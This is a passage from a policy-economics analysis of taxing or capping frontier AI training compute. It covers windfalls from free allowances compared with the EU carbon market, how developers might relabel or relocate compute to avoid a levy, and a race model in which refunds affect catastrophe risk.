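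*A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, adds that computing is not a vice like smoking. It argues that if the economy used less AI, the losses in innovation, productivity and competitiveness would far outweigh the disruption avoided. It also cites the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who likened taxing AI computing resources to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

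The main reply is that these arguments concern taxes meant to raise revenue, while a corrective levy is meant to reduce harm. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) set aside taxes that address harms from AI development, including existential risks. Their summary of tax theory for today's economy recommends taxing activities that harm others, so the result about business inputs doesn't rule out a corrective levy.

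Albrecht accepts that principle but doubts that the harm from compute outweighs its benefits to others. If another unit of training causes $0.7 million of expected harm to outsiders and brings them $0.2 million of benefits, the right levy is $0.5 million. If the figures are reversed, the right policy is a subsidy of $0.5 million.

Some of the objections also apply less to a levy on frontier training than to a tax on all compute. A drug company could keep running existing models without paying the levy, though it might have to wait longer for better ones. Albrecht expects the cost of a training tax to spread to every product that uses the model, but much of that effect would take time to appear because developers pay for training before they set prices.

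The argument about mobile capital depends on the period and the place. If one country taxed compute, suppliers could send new chips elsewhere, so developers, customers and workers in that country would bear more of the cost. They would bear less under a levy that covered most of the world while chips were scarce. In the short run, such a levy on all compute would work much like a tax on suppliers' unusually high profits. Korinek and Lockwood consider taxing those profits an efficient way to raise revenue. But a levy that leaves total compute almost unchanged does little to harm production or to slow AI.

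By slowing AI progress, a levy or cap may hurt workers who use AI to get more done and help those whose jobs it would replace. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that a tax on technology that displaces workers can encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead. Such a tax works less well once AI has taken over most of what workers are paid to do.

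Better evidence would narrow the disagreement. Researchers could measure how much of a levy suppliers bore by comparing chip rents and investment before and after it, inside and outside the country that imposed it. Data on how much rivals save after one developer trains a new kind of model would help measure the benefits Albrecht has in mind. To assess the harms a levy might prevent, researchers would need to know whether models trained with more compute cause more serious incidents, and how much a delay would reduce them. The risk of a catastrophe is the hardest to measure because there may be no comparable event, so any estimate of the right levy would still depend heavily on judgement.

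## When do free allowances give developers a windfall?

Free allowances give developers a windfall when they are worth more than the cap costs them. In the three-developer example, the developers as a group end up slightly poorer even if the government gives away every allowance, but a small rise in the price of AI services would turn that loss into a gain. European power companies made billions of euros from free carbon allowances after 2005 because electricity prices went up.

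### Allowance value, net profit and protection

People use "windfall" for several amounts. The easiest to calculate is the market value of the free allowances. A cap of 6,667 units makes each allowance worth $0.5 million, so together they are worth $3.33 billion a year.

The cap also costs developers money, so the market value of their free allowances overstates how much better off they are. A developer gains overall only if its free allowances and any other gains from the policy are worth more than its losses.

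A cap may also protect established developers from competition, since a newcomer has to obtain allowances before it can train. They can benefit from this even if they get no free allowances.

### Why the example produces no windfall

Suppose the government auctions the allowances, which raises the full price of a unit of compute from $1 million to $1.5 million. At a price of P million dollars, the three developers together use 10,000/P units. Each small rise in the price costs them that rise on every unit they still use, so their total loss, in millions of dollars, is

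∫ (10,000/P) dP from P = 1 to P = 1.5

= 10,000 × ln 1.5 ≈ 4,055

The developers therefore lose about $4.05 billion a year. They pay $3.33 billion of this for allowances, and the other $0.72 billion is lost profit on the 3,333 units they no longer use.

If the government gives the developers all the allowances free, they save the $3.33 billion but still lose the $0.72 billion as a group. A single developer can still gain. If A gets 5,000 allowances, B 1,000 and C 667, A gains $473 million, while B and C together lose almost $1.2 billion.

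This calculation assumes that what a developer earns from its compute doesn't depend on how much its rivals train. In practice, when every developer trains less, each faces weaker competition. It may be able to charge more, or keep customers it would otherwise have lost. The table adds this extra income to the example, assuming that it doesn't change the allowance price:

| Extra income from weaker competition | Result if all allowances are auctioned | Result if all allowances are free | Free share that leaves developers no worse off |
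|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$4.05 billion | −$0.72 billion | More than 100% |
| $1 billion | −$3.05 billion | +$0.28 billion | 92% |
| $2 billion | −$2.05 billion | +$1.28 billion | 62% |
| $3 billion | −$1.05 billion | +$2.28 billion | 32% |
| $5 billion | +$0.95 billion | +$4.28 billion | 0% |

With free allowances, the three developers need only $0.72 billion of extra income to break even. If Anthropic had charged 4.5% more in the first half of 2026 without losing customers, the extra revenue would have covered their combined loss for a year.

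### How European power companies profited

The EU's carbon market opened in 2005, and power companies received most of the allowances they needed for free. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) explain in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* why electricity prices rose anyway. A typical coal plant emits about 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour it produces. If allowances trade at €20 a tonne, producing another megawatt-hour uses up allowances that the company could have sold for €17, so the company adds €17 to its asking price.

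The most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. If that is a coal plant, and demand doesn't change, every plant earns another €17 per megawatt-hour. The effect on profit depends on the plant and on whether its owner has to buy allowances:

| Plant | Change in profit per MWh if it buys allowances | Change in profit per MWh if allowances are free |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | €0 | +€17 |
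| Gas | +€7.40 | +€17 |
| Nuclear (needs no allowances) | +€17 | +€17 |

If a gas plant sets the price instead, as often happened in the Netherlands, the price rises by only €9.60 per megawatt-hour. A coal plant that has to buy its allowances then loses €7.40 on each megawatt-hour.

Sijm and colleagues estimated how closely electricity prices followed carbon costs in 2005, after subtracting fuel costs. In contracts for delivery the following year, the pass-through rate was 78–80% in the Netherlands. In Germany it was 60% for off-peak power and 117% for peak power. A rate above 100% suggests something else also pushed prices up, and they think rising gas prices may explain part of it. Overall, they put the rate at 60–100%.

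Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant (2014) used more detailed data from the Spanish wholesale market and found an average pass-through of about 80%. It reached 100% at peak times when companies didn't have to consider the cost of starting up plants. *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from Fabra's university, UC3M, attributes the high rate partly to daily auctions, which let companies adjust their bids whenever costs changed. Their rivals' costs rose by similar amounts, and customers hardly cut their use.

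Sijm and colleagues estimated profits with a model of the electricity markets in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. At €20 a tonne, the free allowances alone added €5.3–7.7 billion to annual profits. The effect of higher electricity prices was less certain. If the companies had needed to buy every allowance, the change in their profits would have ranged from a gain of €5.9 billion to a loss of €0.5 billion, depending on how customers responded and how much market power the companies used.

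These are rough estimates of what companies could earn in a typical year. Much of the electricity delivered in 2005 had been sold earlier, before carbon prices rose. A consultancy that allowed for this estimated that the four largest Dutch companies had a windfall of only €19 million that year. Sijm and colleagues think €300–600 million is a better estimate for the Dutch power sector in an ordinary year, about half the market value of its free allowances.

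Before the recession pushed carbon prices down, Point Carbon (2008), a research firm working for the campaign group WWF, forecast that power companies in five countries would gain €23–71 billion between 2008 and 2012. It argued that the windfall came from free allocation, not pass-through. That is true of a coal plant in the table above, but the nuclear plant gains €17 without receiving any allowances.

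### How many free allowances would have been enough?

The British power sector emitted 157 million tonnes a year and received free allowances for 134 million, so it had to buy allowances for the rest. According to a consultancy's model cited by Sijm and colleagues, the sector still gained £800 million a year and would have broken even with free allowances for only 45 million tonnes, or 29% of its emissions.

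Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a model of the US economy. They found that the government could protect fossil-fuel companies' profits by giving away only a small percentage of carbon permits. All the permits together would be worth far more than the profits the companies would lose, because customers would bear most of the cost through higher prices.

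In the compute example, by contrast, developers who can't raise prices lose more than all the allowances are worth. The energy industry result would apply to them only if they could pass most of the cost on to others, such as customers or chip suppliers.

### Free allocation in Europe today

Delbeke (2009), a European Commission official, told the US Senate that power companies would lose their free allowances in 2013 because they had raised prices even though the allowances were free. The 2009 law behind the change, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) quotes, said that auctions should "eliminate windfall profits" and put new entrants on the same footing as existing companies.

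Manufacturers kept their free allowances because the EU feared that they would lose business to countries without a carbon price. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) cites an estimate that 15 industrial sectors made windfall profits of €26–46 billion between 2008 and 2019. They made these profits by charging customers for allowances they had received for free, receiving more allowances than they needed, and using international carbon credits to meet their obligations.

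Free allocation is still very large. Companies have received about €255 billion worth of free allowances since 2013, almost as much as the €270 billion the system has raised in revenue, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). The benchmark for each product is the average emissions intensity of the most efficient 10% of plants making it, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission*.

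This year the EU began replacing free allowances with a carbon charge on imports in sectors such as steel. In July the Commission proposed slowing the phase-out of free allowances and extending it to 2038. ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, reports that the proposal would restore 15% of the phased-out allocation from 2028. From 2031, companies would have to invest an amount equal to the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU.

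In November, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to reserve about 121 million free allowances for energy-intensive industries between 2026 and 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. At July's price of about €79 each, they would be worth €9.6 billion. The broader reform is still under negotiation, and environment ministers will discuss it from 11 December, according to the Ukrainian news site European Pravda.

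### Why an AI windfall would look different

A coal plant uses up allowances with every megawatt-hour it sells, but a developer under a training cap uses none when it answers a query, so the cap, like a training levy, adds nothing to the cost of each answer. A cap on inference would be much closer to the European case, because every answer would use up part of an allowance that the developer could have sold.

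Under a training cap, the windfall would come mainly from scarcity. In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used a similar idea to explain why polluting companies might prefer quotas to a tax. Output quotas make a whole industry produce less, as a cartel would, so the price rises. The companies keep the extra income as long as newcomers can't enter. Under a tax, the government collects money from them.

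Under a training cap, developers could still sell as much access to their existing models as their chips allowed. New models would arrive more slowly, so existing ones would face strong rivals later and keep their value for longer.

The size of this gain depends on how much one developer's training hurts the others. Suppose each unit of training costs rival developers a fixed amount in lost sales or lower prices. The cap prevents 3,333 units. With free allowances, developers as a group gain from the cap if this loss is more than about $0.22 million a unit. With auctioned allowances, the loss would have to be more than $1.22 million a unit.

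The true figure is hard to measure. It could be negative, because developers learn from one another's models and might lose useful ideas when their rivals train less. But if AI companies mostly compete for the same customers, $0.22 million is not a high threshold, since it is less than a quarter of what a developer earned from its own last unit of training before the cap.

Existing models would also become more expensive to replace. If A trained a model on 5,000 units just before the cap, it paid $5 billion for compute. A newcomer using the same methods after the cap would pay $7.5 billion, including $2.5 billion for allowances that A did not have to buy. A's advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. If training the same model took half as much compute nine months later, the newcomer would pay $3.75 billion, including $1.25 billion for allowances.

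An established developer with a strong model, like the owner of a nuclear plant, can therefore gain from a cap even if it gets no free allowances. If the government limits training without letting companies trade allowances, the developer is even better protected from competition, because a newcomer without an allocation can't train at all.

The timing would differ too. Electricity companies could change their bids the next day, but prices for AI services would rise more slowly, so developers could lose money in the first year or two and profit after that.

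### How to limit a windfall

Auctioning every allowance would take $3.33 billion a year from the developers in the example. They would keep any gain from weaker competition, and in the last row of the table they are still $0.95 billion better off overall. A newcomer would pay the same price per allowance as A, but A would still have the models it trained before the cap.

The government could instead give away some of the allowances and auction a larger share each year. Suppose 60% are free in the first year, 40% in the second, 20% in the third and none in the fourth. At $0.5 million each, the free allowances are worth $4 billion over the four years. If weaker competition brings developers an extra $3 billion a year, they would lose about $4.2 billion in total under full auctions, so the free allowances would cover almost all of their loss. Giving away every allowance for four years would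 cost the government $13.3 billion.

A declining schedule also fits the likely timing of developers' gains and losses. But the government would have to choose the percentages before it knew how much prices would rise, and developers would have good reason to exaggerate their losses. Europe's experience suggests that companies will also fight to keep their free allowances.

A requirement to reinvest the money, like the one proposed in Europe, might not reduce the windfall much. If A gets allowances worth $1.67 billion and was already planning to spend $3 billion on qualifying projects, it can meet the requirement without changing its plans.

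ECN, a Dutch energy research institute, considered giving free allowances to electricity consumers instead. The AI equivalent would be to give them to the public or to AI companies' customers, who could sell them to developers. Developers would then pay as much as they would at an auction, and the money would go to people who might be paying higher prices.

The government can also tax the allowances. According to Sterner and Höglund, the US Congress taxed permits for chlorofluorocarbons and halons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to limit the windfall for the companies that received the permits.

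In the example, a tax of $0.4 million on each allowance used would reduce the allowance's market price from $0.5 million to $0.1 million. Developers would still pay $1.5 million for a unit of compute, so they would still use 6,667 units, and the government would collect $2.67 billion. A tax higher than $0.5 million would make the allowances worthless and reduce training below the cap. At $0.6 million, developers would use only 6,250 units.

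A tax on allowances can't recover the extra profit from existing models. Spain targeted extra profit more directly, with a levy on power companies that had built the value of free allowances into their prices, and in 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law allowed it. An electricity regulator can use the carbon price and the emissions of the plant that sets the electricity price to estimate the extra income. A regulator of AI companies would have to estimate what a company would have charged if its rivals had trained more.

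## Would developers train less, or move and relabel the compute?

Developers would probably do some of each, depending on what the levy or cap counts. If it counts only the final training run of each model, a developer can continue most of its research and pay very little. If it counts all compute in one country, the developer can still train abroad or find algorithms that need fewer operations. The three-developer example treats a one-third fall in taxed compute as a one-third fall in training, but in practice developers would have moved or relabeled some of the missing compute.

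### One pool of chips

Much of the evidence on how easily compute moves comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale. According to Gan, the company calls its compute a single, fungible pool and says it plans and assesses that compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but that figure rests on best-effort labels for a single week. A tax inspector trying to measure how much compute went to training might find few records to check.

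The split also changes quickly. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Total spending nearly quadrupled over that year, so Anthropic may have changed the split mostly by how it used new chips.

Some compute is harder to move. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control the chips its cloud partners use to sell its models, in which case it can't switch them to research. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

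### Less training, more inference

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites an estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute per request can replace about 99% of a model's training compute.

Few companies would cut training compute a hundredfold and make up for it with more inference if the product were popular. Suppose a model takes 500 units of compute to train, and each unit costs $1 million plus the $0.5 million levy. Training on 5 units instead saves $742.5 million. If every request then needs 100 times as much inference, the company saves money overall only if serving the original model would have cost less than $7.5 million over its life. Without the levy, that threshold would be $5 million.

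Smaller shifts from training to inference are much more plausible. Suppose the same rate of exchange holds for small changes, and a developer chooses the cheapest mix of the two for a given level of performance. When the levy raises the price of training by half, the developer cuts training compute by 15–18% and raises inference by 22–28%, and its model performs as well as before. On these assumptions, about half of the one-third cut in the example could happen without loss of capability.

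*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that methods like these have made the link between training compute and capability "empirically false at the frontier", and that training thresholds should be used only to select models for closer study. That conclusion is too strong when applied to a levy, because replacing most of a model's training with inference quickly becomes expensive. But the paper also describes software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory, which can add a lot of capability with no extra training.

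Taxing inference as well would remove the reason to switch from training to inference. While chips are scarce, though, a tax on all compute falls mostly on suppliers and barely reduces the total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute. This might suit a threshold, but it would make an odd tax base because the tax on each extra unit would shrink as runs grew. Doubling training compute from 5,000 units to 10,000 would add the same tax as doubling it from one to two.

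Inference is also getting harder to distinguish from training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) separates inference that serves users from inference inside a training programme. During training, a model might attempt a problem many times, and the developer might train the next version on the best attempts. Ord thinks repeated rounds of this could amount to a form of recursive self-improvement. A levy would have to count such inference as training because of its purpose, even if the chips do the same work as when they answer a customer.

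Regulators may be able to tell training from inference for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitoring can distinguish them by their patterns of computation, but that this may stop working as the patterns converge.

### Experiments and borrowed capability

Revenue from a levy on final training runs alone could fall even while developers use more compute for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, with no levy to avoid, used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. It thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

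A tax or cap that covered all research compute would fix this, but outsiders can't easily check how much a developer uses. For 2024, Epoch AI had to combine press reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates of what each released model's final run cost. A tax authority would need the company's records.

The unit used to measure compute also matters. Epoch AI points out that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. If an experiment gets half as many FLOP as a final run from each dollar of chip time, a developer would pay half as much per dollar under a levy on FLOP. A charge per chip-hour would treat both alike.

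Other methods use so little compute that counting it toward a tax or cap would have little effect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many post-training improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that some raise it more than a twentyfold increase would. Even if the levy defined training compute as broadly as the EU does, fine-tuning would add little to the bill.

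The same is true of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a 750-token exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At that rate, generating a trillion tokens of training data takes roughly one unit, so the levy would be about $0.5 million. The new model may gain abilities that took hundreds of units to create in the old one. To charge for those abilities, the government would have to assign part of the old model's training compute to the new model, even when different companies own them.

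Suppose developer A uses 5,000 units for research and 5,000 for inference, and a tenth of its research compute goes on final runs. Its bill and its ways of reducing it depend on the definition:

| Compute that counts | Levy if A changes nothing | Ways to owe less without a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $250 million | More experiments, fine-tuning, generated data or inference; training abroad; better algorithms |
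| All research, including generated data | $2.5 billion | More inference; labelling research as customer service; training abroad; better algorithms |
| All compute in the country | $5 billion | Training abroad; better algorithms |
| All A's compute anywhere | $5 billion | Buying data or models from other companies; better algorithms |

To collect $2.5 billion from final runs alone, the government would have to charge $5 million a unit. A would then save ten times as much on every unit it relabeled.

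### Splitting runs to stay under a threshold

Suppose the levy is $0.5 million per unit and applies to every unit of any run larger than 100 units, or 10^26 FLOP. A 99-unit run would owe nothing and a 101-unit run would owe $50.5 million, so developers would have good reason to stop just below the threshold. European cement plants facing a similar threshold produced just enough to stay above it. Charging only for the units above 100 would reduce the 101-unit run's bill to $0.5 million. But developers would still have reason to split large runs, because one 500-unit run would owe $200 million and five 100-unit runs would owe nothing.

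Developers have limited scope to avoid a tax or cap by training several small models, because these are a poor substitute for one large one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that thresholds are hard for the most advanced developers to evade, because cutting training compute usually means accepting a weaker model. A bigger risk is that a developer trains one model in several stages and reports each stage as a separate run. The law can prevent this by counting all the compute that went into a model, including any earlier version it was built from.

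If an annual levy applies to each developer's total training compute, with no threshold, a company gains nothing by splitting its training runs internally. Developers could still pay other companies to train models for them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a levy on a short list of frontier labs would miss a lot of computing capacity. Cloud companies could instead report or collect the levy on every large training job, regardless of who ordered it.

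### Does scarcity make algorithms more efficient?

No definition based on FLOP can catch an algorithm that trains an equally capable model with fewer operations. A levy would give developers more reason to look for such algorithms, but it is unclear how many more they would find.

The usual example is China, to which the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers to do more with less compute. DeepSeek used only part of its model for each token and compressed some of the data the model keeps in memory. They say DeepSeek matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost.

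Another explanation is that a company behind the frontier can copy ideas that its rivals have already paid to test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI spends roughly ten times as much on compute as MiniMax or Z.ai, and that frontier companies need many experiments to learn which ideas work. Efficiency has also improved at companies with plenty of chips. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. A better test would compare how quickly Chinese and American algorithms improved before and after the export controls, allowing for ideas that each side took from the other.

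A levy could also slow the search for better algorithms, because developers need compute to test them. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, cutting research compute by a third would lengthen a nine-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency to about eleven months. Over three years, efficiency would rise about 10-fold instead of 16-fold.

### How falling costs change a levy or cap

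Suppose that over the next three years the price of compute halves, while algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months and so rises 16-fold. The government leaves the levy at $0.5 million a unit, or the cap at 6,667 units. The table assumes that developers would spend the same total on compute and levy as they do today:

| | Today | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit before the levy | $1 million | $0.5 million |
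| Levy as a share of that price | 50% | 100% |
| Units needed for a model that takes 500 today | 500 | 31 |
| Levy on that model | $250 million | $16 million |
| Total units used under the levy | 6,667 | 10,000 |
| The same total in today's equivalent | 6,667 | 160,000 |
| The cap in today's equivalent | 6,667 | 106,667 |

With the levy, developers use half as much compute as they would without it, a larger reduction than before. But the levy hardly affects the cost of building a model as capable as today's. The cap still limits developers to 6,667 units, but they can do as much with those as they could with 106,667 today.

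To hold capability at today's level, the government would have to cut the cap to 417 units or raise the levy to $23.5 million a unit, 47 times the price of the compute. Such a rate would be difficult to defend, and developers facing it would work hard to avoid each taxed unit.

The cost of using models is falling even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate doesn't cover training costs, so it matters most for a levy that includes inference. If the whole fall came from needing fewer operations, the levy on a given task would also shrink 13-fold each year.

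Chip rental prices rose sharply during 2026, so a levy fixed in dollars at the start of the year would have shrunk relative to the price of compute.

Governments can update a compute threshold as algorithms improve, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do this with its 10^25 FLOP threshold. They could also count "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for algorithmic progress as governments adjust taxes for inflation. But there is no agreed way to calculate it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, and someone would have to choose a performance measure to base it on. Developers would fight over that choice because billions of dollars would depend on each revision.

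A threshold in dollars has a different weakness because it exempts larger runs as the price of compute falls. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, a run of that size is at both limits. At half that price, a run could reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied.

### Training abroad

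A finished model is a file, so a developer can train it in one country and sell access in another. Moving the training itself takes longer because new data centres take time to build, and existing contracts can be expensive to leave. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 whether or not it uses the chips.

Returning some of the revenue can persuade developers to stay, which is one reason the EU gives free allowances to manufacturers. Suppose training abroad costs an extra $0.3 million a unit. B can move its training, but A and C can't. With a levy of $0.5 million and no refund, B leaves, because it saves $0.2 million on every unit. A refund of $0.2 million for each unit trained at home makes the two locations equally expensive, and B stays. The table also shows a fixed refund that a developer loses if it trains anything abroad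 (figures rounded):

| Refund | Units trained at home | Units trained abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,667 | 2,308 | 6,974 |
| $0.2 million per unit trained at home | 7,692 | 0 | 7,692 |
| Fixed, lost if the developer trains abroad | 6,667 | 0 | 6,667 |

The refund per unit keeps B at home, but it also lowers the effective levy on A and C, which would have stayed anyway. Total training is 10% higher than with no refund. B trains no more than it would have abroad, because a unit costs it $1.3 million in both places.

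A fixed refund of about $430 million is enough to keep B at home and still leaves it facing the full levy. But the government may not know which developers can move. Offering all three a fixed refund in proportion to their original size would cost about $1.43 billion, or 43% of the revenue. The government would also have to check that none of them was training abroad. Otherwise B could keep a small operation at home, collect the refund and do most of its training elsewhere.

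A government can also tax its own companies' foreign compute. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that US technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and hadn't yet told his officials about the plan, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He said the aim was to keep data centres out of China's reach, and he singled out a $15 billion Google investment in Finland, as Information Age reports.

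Such a tax, combined with a domestic levy, could stop relocation even without a refund. If it added $0.2 million to each unit of training done abroad, B would gain nothing by leaving, and total use would be 6,667 units. But Trump didn't say whether the tax would apply to data centres that American companies only lease. In Australia, specialist landlords own 87% of capacity, according to the industry body Data Centres Australia. If leasing were exempt, developers that already rent most of their chips could rent them in another country.

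Irwin and colleagues' token tax avoids the problem by charging where customers use a model, wherever the company runs it. A training levy could similarly charge for the compute used to train every model sold in the country. Foreign developers would then pay on the same terms as domestic ones, but the government would need reliable records of training in other countries. The levy would still miss a model that a foreign company kept for its own research.

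## Can returned money speed up a race between developers?

Returned money can speed up a race if most of it goes to the winner, or if it keeps more developers in the race. Equal payments can slow the race if developers would lose them in a catastrophe. In a race, part of the value of training comes at rivals' expense. A developer that finishes first takes customers the others would have had, and the industry gains nothing from that transfer.

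### A levy on a pure contest

Suppose three equal developers compete for a market worth $15 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total training compute. If a unit costs P million dollars, a developer using x of the X units expects to earn, in millions,

15,000(x/X) − Px

Each developer adds compute until another unit raises its expected winnings by only P. With three equal developers, this happens when

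X = 10,000/P

Total demand is therefore the same as in the earlier three-developer example: 10,000 units without a levy and 6,667 with a levy of $0.5 million. But this time the levy leaves the developers no worse off. With or without it, each spends $3.33 billion, has a one-in-three chance of winning and makes an average profit of $1.67 billion. They all train less, so none falls behind, and the money they save on compute covers the levy.

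Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, worked out when taxes on firms in such contests raise revenue without reducing the firms' profits. In a pure contest, developers are as well off with the tax as before, even without a refund. If the government returns the $3.33 billion in equal fixed sums, each developer gains $1.11 billion and total use stays at 6,667 units. Real training also creates value that isn't taken from rivals, so developers would probably lose something from a levy, but less than the $4.05 billion in the earlier example.

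Paying all the revenue to the winner would cancel the levy's effect. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of compute, so on average it gets back what it paid, and total compute use returns to 10,000 units, as it does when refunds are proportional to levy payments.

### Repaying what developers spend

Chowdhury, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal reimbursement schemes in contests*, compared ways of repaying two players for what they spend on a contest. If the players are equal and an outsider provides the money, their formulas imply the following increases in total spending:

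| Who gets money back | Half of spending repaid | All of spending repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | +100% | No limit |
| The winner | +60% | +300% |
| The loser | +14% | +33% |

Repaying the winner makes winning more valuable. This has a stronger effect than repaying the loser, which makes losing less expensive. If the players value the prize differently, fully repaying the winner makes the player who values it less more likely to win.

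A levy could also move money from one developer to another. Chowdhury and colleagues show that when the loser repays half the winner's costs, two equal players double their spending and their expected profits fall to zero. When the winner repays the loser, the expected payments cancel out and neither player changes its spending, whatever the repayment rate.

Much of this research is about getting more effort out of contestants. Matros and Armanios (2009), in *Tullock's contest with reimbursements*, found that total spending, net of reimbursements, is highest when the winner is repaid and lowest when losers are repaid. A government that wants less training would therefore rather repay losers than the winner. But even repaying losers increases training compared with no repayment, so a fixed refund would suit it better.

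### A race with a shared risk

These contests leave out the risk of catastrophe, one of the main reasons for a levy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that compete for a commercial prize but would all lose everything in a catastrophe. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. A larger share lets it finish sooner but, in the baseline, makes a catastrophe more likely.

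With N developers, each one's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here T is the number of months a developer takes to finish, r is the monthly discount rate, Π is the prize and p is the developer's chance of winning it. B is what each developer is worth even if it loses, and is unrelated to developer B. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies the odds that the developer wins rather than that rival by e^κ, so κ (kappa) measures how much finishing earlier improves the chance of winning.

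In the baseline there are three equal developers, the prize is worth 3B, r is 0.25% and κ is 0.075. Each developer therefore expects to receive 2B, which is B plus a one-third chance of 3B. Finishing a month earlier raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the 2B. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

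Against this, the developer weighs the extra risk of losing everything. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if all the developers took a month longer. (Cumulative hazard adds up the risk over time. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.) One developer controls only a third of V, so it accepts another month only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, or V is at least 8.3%. In general, the developers settle where

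V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the developers' total value, one half in the baseline.

If one rule sets the same research share for all developers, they finish together and nobody's chance of winning changes. They also take the whole of V into account. Another month is then worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%, whereas the hurdle is 33 times as high when they race. In the baseline, racing developers put half their compute into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their combined payoff reduces research to 0.06% of compute. The race then takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

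The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into research. Gan then chose κ so that the race produces that share, so the 8.3% hurdle isn't evidence of how strongly real developers compete. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule.

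### Adding refunds to the race

Gan's paper doesn't include refunds. The calculations below add them to its formulas and are not Gan's results. They hold κ fixed and leave out the levy's direct effect of making research more expensive.

Suppose the government promises the three developers a total of 1.5B when they finish, provided there is no catastrophe. If each gets 0.5B, the prize's share of total value falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the hurdle falls to about 6.75%, because winning matters less and every developer has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the winner gets all of it, the prize's share rises to 0.6 and the hurdle rises to about 9.75%.

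The table also includes refunds based on market share, assuming that the two losers split the remaining sales equally:

| How the government divides 1.5B | Prize's share of total value | Hurdle | Compute used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Equally | 0.40 | 6.75% | 24% | 65% |
| By sales, winner has 60% | 0.48 | 7.95% | 43% | 73% |
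| By sales, winner has 80% | 0.54 | 8.85% | 71% | 79% |
| All to the winner | 0.60 | 9.75% | 95% | 81% |

A refund raises the hurdle when the share of it that depends on winning is larger than the prize's existing share of total value. With the baseline prize, a refund based on market share speeds up the race if the winner expects more than two thirds of sales. The same would be true of other ways of spending the revenue, such as large government contracts for whoever has the best model.

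The effect would be much smaller at realistic amounts. If the developers were together worth $1 trillion, the 1.5B in the table would be $250 billion, or 75 years of revenue from the levy in the earlier example. A $10 billion bonus for the winner would raise the hurdle by less than 0.1 percentage points. Dividing the $10 billion equally would lower the hurdle by about as much.

The effect of returned money also depends on when it is paid. Money a developer has already received, and would have whether or not it slowed down, doesn't affect this choice, for the same reason that a fixed refund doesn't affect how much compute it uses. The equal payments reduce research only because a catastrophe would end the payments. A government could strengthen this effect by holding the money until the dangerous period was over, but developers short of cash would object, and they might not trust a later government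 to pay.

### Refunds that add competitors

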